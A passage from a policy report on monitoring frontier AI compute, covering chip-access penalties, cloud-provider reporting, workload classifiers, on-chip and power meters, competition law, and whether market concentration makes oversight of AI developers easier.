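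Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. For a developer that needs new chips every month, losing that access would hurt far more than a fine. But a government might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for a late or inaccurate report, so smaller penalties would still be necessary.

### Duties on cloud providers

The companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could check some of what the two developers report. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware types, power draw and network use to bill customers and run their services. Ansari rates using these records as possible today. The 2023 executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which he treats as a working precedent for wider customer checks.

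One proposal has the cloud provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This works for a customer with one provider. OpenAI rents from five, and each sees only the chip-hours it supplies, so a government would have to combine their records. The government would also need separate rules for Google and Meta, which own most of their chips and would be reporting on themselves.

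Software can infer some of what a computing job is doing from external signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training this way with 95% accuracy. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 50 are training runs. If the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds, it finds 47 or 48 of the training runs and wrongly flags about as many other jobs. About half the jobs investigators checked would be false alarms, which is tolerable. It's more worrying that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their training.

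They are also least useful for detecting a move from serving customers to running AI researchers, because power and network signals may look similar for both. To tell them apart, a provider would have to know who sends the requests and why. Ansari points out that checking customers is harder for inference than for training, because providers handle huge numbers of small, automated requests. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy.

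Cloud companies may also have conflicts of interest as enforcers. Google, for example, would be reporting on Anthropic, a customer that it invests in and that competes with its own AI laboratory. Sending the records straight to the regulator would limit what Google's researchers could learn from them, but Google would still know how many chips Anthropic rents and how heavily it uses them, as it does now.

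Richardson and colleagues argue that American reporting duties would complement export controls because the duties can cover chips already installed in other countries. Every operator they could link to investment was American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight. A host government may resent American reporting duties on a data centre that it built to be independent, and could look for another operator.

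### Meters on the chips

A chip could count its own operations, which would make reports harder to falsify. H100s already have counters for operations, memory access and power, meant for debugging. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option, but also the easiest to cheat because firmware can access them.

Stronger designs need new hardware. One would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Together they would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Another design routes everything that enters or leaves the AI chip through a separate processor in a sealed case. This processor is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much the routing would slow the chip down.

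Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop metering hardware and another 4 years to deploy it widely. Rapid growth in compute could shorten deployment. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has a meter, chips without one would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Those older chips would still probably provide more compute than all the AI chips in the world today.

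Even a perfect meter would only count operations. In the invented example above, it would show that 20,000 H100e had gone idle, but a chip that switched from customers to AI research could show the same count before and after. Meters therefore suit an international agreement that limits total compute better, because governments there don't trust each other's reports. For domestic oversight of reallocation, meters would add cost and several years of delay, and regulators would still need the scheduler's records to see what the chips were used for.

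Power meters are a simpler alternative, since data centres already have them. They can show that a large site is busy, but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

### Competition law

Competition authorities already have staff, courts and legal powers, so they can act without new technology. Their main tool for dealing with concentration is merger review, which doesn't cover a developer that moves its own chips from serving customers to research. Leases, such as the Colossus 1 lease, can also raise the HHI without a merger.

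Authorities can also act when a dominant company uses its position to exclude competitors. If a cloud company cut off a rival developer's chips to help its own laboratory, that might qualify, but a case would take years and the advantage might last only months. American law also generally lets companies choose their customers, so Meta could turn down Anthropic's request for chips.

The FTC's power to demand information may be the more useful one. It can order companies to answer questions for a study even when no merger is planned, as it did in 2024 when it studied the cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. It could ask the same companies how they divide their compute. A single study would show that division at only one point in time, so the FTC would have to repeat it often to show reallocation.

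Competition law can also hinder a coordinated slowdown. After the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between laboratories and countries. But competitors that tell each other how much capacity they will withhold, and when, could be investigated for collusion. Reporting to a government body instead would reduce that risk, and a law that expressly allows safety agreements could remove it.

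### Whether concentration makes oversight easier

Belfield considers it an advantage that governments can focus on 5 to 10 companies, since frontier AI depends on large, visible and expensive sites. He adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled goods used in nuclear technology each have 6 to 59.

The ownership figures support him. Reports from seven companies would have covered about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that compute had been split evenly among a thousand companies, a regulator would have needed about 780 reports for the same coverage, and many of the companies would have had no staff to prepare them.

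Some competition remedies would make total compute harder to monitor. A government that broke up the largest fleets of chips, or paid for many smaller ones, would weaken the hold of a few companies but spread the chips among more owners. A duty to treat all customers alike would conflict less with monitoring, because the chips could stay with the same owners.

Belfield's argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous training runs, and he accepts that it would be weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or training spread across many sites. Ord expects inference to spread across many sites, which would make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective. So far the growth of inference hasn't spread compute among more owners, since the hyperscalers' share rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

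When few companies report their compute, each report also matters more. If Google left half its chips out of a report, an eighth of the world's AI compute would go uncounted. Companies of that size can afford long legal disputes, and a government that rents their cloud services may be reluctant to start one. If OpenAI and Anthropic end up using most of the world's AI compute, as Patel forecasts, two reports would cover most of how that compute is used, and either company could use a false entry to hide a project that takes more compute than most companies have in total.
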